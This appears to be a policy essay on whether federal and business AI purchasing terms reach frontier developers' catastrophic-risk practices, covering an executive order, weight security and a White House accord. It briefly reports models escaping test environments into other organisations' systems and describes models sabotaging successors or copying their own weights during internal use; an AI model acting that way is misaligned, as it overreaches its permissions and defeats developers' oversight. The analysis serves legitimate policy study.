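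Frontier developers can have safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If racing adds to the danger, as it does in Gan's model, that is a good reason to withhold it. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more.

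Anthropic and METR dealt with this by agreeing that METR could say when it had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Purchasing contracts could use the same arrangement, with the buyer getting the assessor's conclusions and a list of what was withheld, and the assessor seeing the withheld material. In March, NIST (2026) announced research on testing methods that would satisfy both developers' requirements and evaluators' scientific standards. Such methods would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the buyer would still have to trust the assessor's reading of evidence the buyer cannot see. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, looking at the same material, were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

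The other objection is cost, and it is strongest for small suppliers. If ten agencies each commission a $3m assessment of the same model, they and the supplier spend $30m to learn roughly what they could have learned from one. A company with 20 employees that sells a permitting tool could not pay for even one assessment, and would learn little from it, since the dangerous capabilities are in a model it rents from a developer. The developer could pay for one assessment and let every reseller and agency rely on the result. Each agency would then only need to check that the assessment covers the version it is buying and that the reseller has not removed any safeguards.

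## Which catastrophic-risk practices purchasing terms reach

An assessor can check whether a supplier kept its contractual promises, but most AI contracts contain few about catastrophic risk. Because a contract covers a delivered product, its terms concern how the product behaves, what happens to the customer's data and who pays when something breaks. Buyers rarely ask about the period before a model goes on sale, when the developer trains it, tests it and often uses it internally.

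Models have already caused trouble during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A customer that later bought one of these models would have no grounds for complaint under an ordinary contract, because the product it received worked.

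On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Under the accord, companies should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment both during training and after release. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee both checks and see that problems get fixed. No purchasing rule reaches this far into development. But the accord is voluntary, and Mascellino's account mentions no link to federal contracts. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

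Current purchasing terms treat the main catastrophic-risk practices very differently.

| Practice | Government terms | Business terms | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Agencies can ask for results; the June 2026 order offers voluntary tests of hacking ability | Buyers seldom ask | Agencies may collect results but do not require the tests |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | GSA wants notice if they weaken; the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term pushes the other way | AIUC-1 requires them; customers complain about refusals | Mixed |
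| Security of model weights | Congress has ordered defence requirements, which have not reached contracts | Ordinary security demands cover part of it | Closest to a requirement |
| Tests and monitoring for misaligned behaviour | GSA wants a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps | Buyers welcome monitoring of agents they use | Rewarded only in the delivered product |
| Limits on internal use before release | Almost none | None | Ignored |
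| Willingness to delay | The Pentagon gives priority to speed | Customers move to the strongest model | Contracts work against it |

### The June 2026 executive order

The closest link between federal purchasing and tests for dangerous capabilities is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Tillipman recounts that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after technology leaders objected, and that the version Trump signed 12 days later allowed up to 30 days.

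The process in the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
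3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order has a disclaimer that nothing in this process authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that objects to a designation has no remedy under it.

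The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold. CAISI's separate voluntary tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

#### What followed the August deadline

Officials had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework for developers. On 4 August the White House presented the completed framework to companies at a staff-level meeting, and the companies there agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

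Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described parts of the framework. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it defines neither clearly. During government review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. A month earlier, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) had reported a lawsuit over the secrecy. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI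 models, top official says*).

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that a detailed hacking benchmark may have to stay secret, but that does not explain why the criteria for trusted partners should be secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publishing those criteria. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, so suppliers would not be paying their own assessors.

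#### Whether agencies can buy on the strength of it

A contracting officer would find the framework hard to use in a public solicitation, because bidders cannot see the classified threshold. The officer could instead ask whether a bidder took part in the process, or give credit for taking part. GSA's October clause was the obvious place for such a question, but it apparently doesn't include one. Individual agencies may already ask, especially in classified purchases, which outsiders do not see.

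One provision of the order does connect the designation to sales. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Tillipman sees this as the beginning of a federal distribution channel. If so, the order rewards developers for building models that are very good at hacking, because that ability qualifies a model for the designation. The channel still has a sound defensive purpose, since the same ability helps a hospital find its own weaknesses before an attacker does.

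### Tests and safeguards against misuse

Government and business purchasing terms generally don't require dangerous-capability tests before release, because individual buyers have little use for the results. CAISI, the central testing office, has more reason to want them. It and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

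When a developer submits a near-final version for testing under the June order, the results apply to the model customers will get. But by then the developer has paid for the training and planned the launch, and its employees may have been using the model for some time. The developer could respond to a bad result fairly cheaply by adding a filter, but retraining the model would be expensive and could take months.

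Purchasing terms can push suppliers to strengthen or weaken safeguards against misuse. GSA's clause makes suppliers report weaker guardrails, while complaints about refusals gave Anthropic a reason to trigger its safeguards less often. The strongest reward for good safeguards in 2026 came from export controls rather than purchasing. In June the Commerce Department's controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that officials accepted Fable 5's release only after rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the classifiers that made the model refuse dangerous requests and explain their limits. A developer with poor classifiers would presumably have found it harder to get its model released.

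In this case, having good safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone, which was worth far more than any federal contract.

Leicht adds that this approach cannot work for open models. The government's framework therefore applies only to developers that can still control their models after release. There is a practical case for this, since nobody can recall an open model once it is public. Closed models have also generally been ahead, so testing them first gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But a developer can avoid the framework by publishing its weights.

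### Security of model weights

Securing model weights against theft is the catastrophic-risk practice that buyers themselves have most reason to want. An enemy that stole a model a military relies on could use it, and could also study it to find ways of tricking the military's copy. Some customers pay for a version fine-tuned on their own data, and a thief who stole that version might be able to extract the data. Measures that protect customer records, such as strict access controls and logging, also make weights harder to steal.

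A June 2026 national security memorandum directs US agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Congress had already gone further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025.

Under section 1513 of the act, the Pentagon must write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI and add it to its purchasing regulations. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the rules will apply to companies with contracts or agreements to develop, deploy, store or host the AI systems covered. "Agreements" might include the other transaction agreements that frontier developers signed in 2025. The purchasing regulations do not normally govern those agreements, so the Pentagon would probably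 have to negotiate the same terms into each one.

Section 1512 covers the department's own conduct, requiring a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, including protections against AI-specific threats, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. A third provision, section 1533, sets up a team to assess AI models across the department, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The team could give the Pentagon the expertise to check suppliers' claims.

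#### How far the defence act has reached contracts

Almost a year after the act passed, the Pentagon does not appear to have issued the contract rules. Section 1513 sets no deadline for them and required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Changes to federal purchasing regulations can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. On that timeline, the rules would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, or later. A frontier developer will probably release several generations of models before then.

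The department must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI down. That test is sensible in principle, but it probably favours the measures that slow AI least. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports section 1513 and describes its purpose as mitigating risks to the department. If officials count only those risks, they will leave out most of the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

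Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* says that companies that invested early in meeting the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity requirements gained a valuable competitive edge, and it expects early investment in meeting the AI rules to bring a similar advantage. But the Pentagon has suspended the next phase of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program, which gives developers a reason to wait. According to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*, the suspension was probably due in part to businesses struggling to meet existing standards. In September, officials were still reviewing contractors' suggestions for reform (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

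#### Whether better security would spread to other customers

Thieves need only one copy of the weights, so security depends heavily on the least protected copy. In a hypothetical example, a developer keeps its weights in four places: its own research cluster, two commercial clouds and a government cloud. Each copy has an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, which better protection would cut to 0.2 per cent.

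| Copies that get better protection | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Only the government's copy | 6.1% |
| All four copies | 0.8% |

The government would remove about a fifth of the risk by paying to protect only its own copy, and about nine-tenths by requiring the developer to protect every copy.

Business buyers have a similar effect. A SOC 2 report covers the systems a supplier uses to serve its customers and may leave out the research cluster, where many employees work with the weights and the latest model is kept before it goes on sale. RAND's authorisation proposal would protect weights better than current rules do because it would also cover the developer's own systems.

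### One model or a separate government version

Whether a federal requirement helps anyone else depends on how much the government's product has in common with what other customers use. So far, developers have changed hosting and model behaviour for the government but kept the expensive training the same for everyone.

Some products mainly change where the model runs. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, lets agencies use OpenAI's models inside their own Microsoft cloud. Others also change how the model behaves. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that these models refuse less often when working with classified information, but had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models.

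Dangerous-capability tests on a model that customers share should help all of them. Training that makes the model less likely to deceive users should too, although later fine-tuning could undo some of the effect. Hosting security and misuse filters are easier to limit to particular customers.

Keeping government and consumer versions separate can also protect the public. A developer can drop some of its limits for the Pentagon and keep them in its consumer app, so the "any lawful use" term need not weaken safeguards elsewhere. For the same reason, a federal requirement for stricter filters might leave the consumer app unchanged unless the contract covered every version.

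### Misaligned behaviour and internal use

Buyers care whether an AI agent behaves badly on their own systems, which is why banks helped design monitoring for their agents and GSA wants records of what an agent did. But developers also use their strongest models internally to write code and do research, sometimes on the systems that will train the next model. A model trying to sabotage its successor or copy its own weights would have its best opportunity there. Customers aren't present for this internal use, so they won't notice misbehavior or pay for monitoring. Developers have their own reasons to watch these models, since they don't want their research sabotaged. But they are also racing each other, and more monitoring can slow research.

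Only one government term might restrict internal use. Axios reported that, under the August framework, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. This probably means government employees, because the order makes protection against insider threats a condition of the government's access. If it means the developer's staff, it limits internal use for 30 days at most, and only after they have had the model for some time.

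Developers have resisted broader oversight of models before release. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and jointly asked the White House to let them keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) during development without government interference. The request is reasonable on its own, since developers compare versions constantly and could not wait for an official each time. It also suggests that companies would fight a contract term limiting what they do with a model before release.

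Proposals in Congress differ in how early in a model's development they would apply. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill focuses on commercial models already in use, so it probably would not cover most of the period before release.

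### Willingness to delay

Purchasing gives developers very little reason to delay a release. Customers usually want the strongest model available, and the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

A delay can also cost more than the contracts at stake. Anthropic earns about $5.7bn a month. If a new model would raise this by 5 per cent, waiting 30 days would cost $285m in sales, more than its Pentagon agreement could have paid over two years. The June order's review would probably cost less, since a developer can use the 30 days to prepare its launch and its main rivals may be waiting too. But developers of open models do not have to wait, and the review will probably not cover companies with less advanced models.

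The best-documented delay of 2026 came from political pressure. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* links OpenAI's cooperation to the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank from the other side of politics, had reached a similar view in June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that an order presented as voluntary had really established preapproval for frontier models.

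If both are right, the government made a leading developer wait without offering or withholding a contract. Purchasing may still have played a part, because OpenAI wanted to keep the government as a customer. Tillipman notes that the June national security memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies, including subcontractors. But neither the export controls nor the request to OpenAI rewarded a developer for deciding by itself that a model was not ready, and a developer that did so would lose sales.

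### What a clause that reached development would contain

Government contracts can reach inside a company when officials want them to. The facility clearance that Anthropic needed for classified work, for example, depends on a company's ownership, staff and premises. A clause on catastrophic risk could work in a similar way. It would need terms along these lines:

- The developer makes the commitments itself, even when an agency buys the model from a cloud company or reseller.
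- The commitments cover every model above a published capability threshold, including models that the developer uses internally and does not sell.
- The developer completes named tests before it gives a model extensive access to its own systems, and repeats them before release.
- One security standard applies to every copy of the weights.
- The developer reports serious incidents that happen in training, testing or internal use, perhaps within the 72 hours that GSA allows for violations of its clause.
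- The government chooses an assessor, who can read the company's internal records.
- The agency does not penalise a supplier that misses a delivery date because of a documented safety problem.

The last term would be unusual. Standard federal clauses excuse a contractor for delays beyond its control, but a developer that chose to hold back a model out of caution would not qualify and could face termination or a poor performance rating.

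An agency could begin with a much shorter clause asking bidders to certify that they follow the White House accord. The signatories have already promised to do so, so they could not easily object, and a knowingly false certificate could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. But as Mascellino describes it, the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop training or hold back a release. An auditor could report that every control was working at a company that had decided to accept a very high risk.

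Damages would be a weak penalty for breaking a clause like this, because the agency itself would have lost little. Making compliance a condition of eligibility would work better, because a developer that broke the clause could not compete for new contracts.

Finally, a court might find that the executive branch lacked authority to impose such a clause. The president can set purchasing policy to make federal buying more economical and efficient. In 2021 President Biden relied on that power to require federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Several appeals courts kept the mandate blocked, partly because it reached so far into how contractors ran their workplaces, although the Ninth Circuit upheld it in a decision that was later vacated. A developer could make the same argument against a clause on how it trains and uses models that the government never buys. The government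 could reply that it depends on these companies and that a stolen or sabotaged model would harm its own operations, a closer connection than in the vaccine cases.

Congress could settle the question by writing the conditions into a statute, as it did for accessible technology. *The Frontier Act*, a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would go further by putting both the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. Such a law could bind even developers with no interest in selling to the government.
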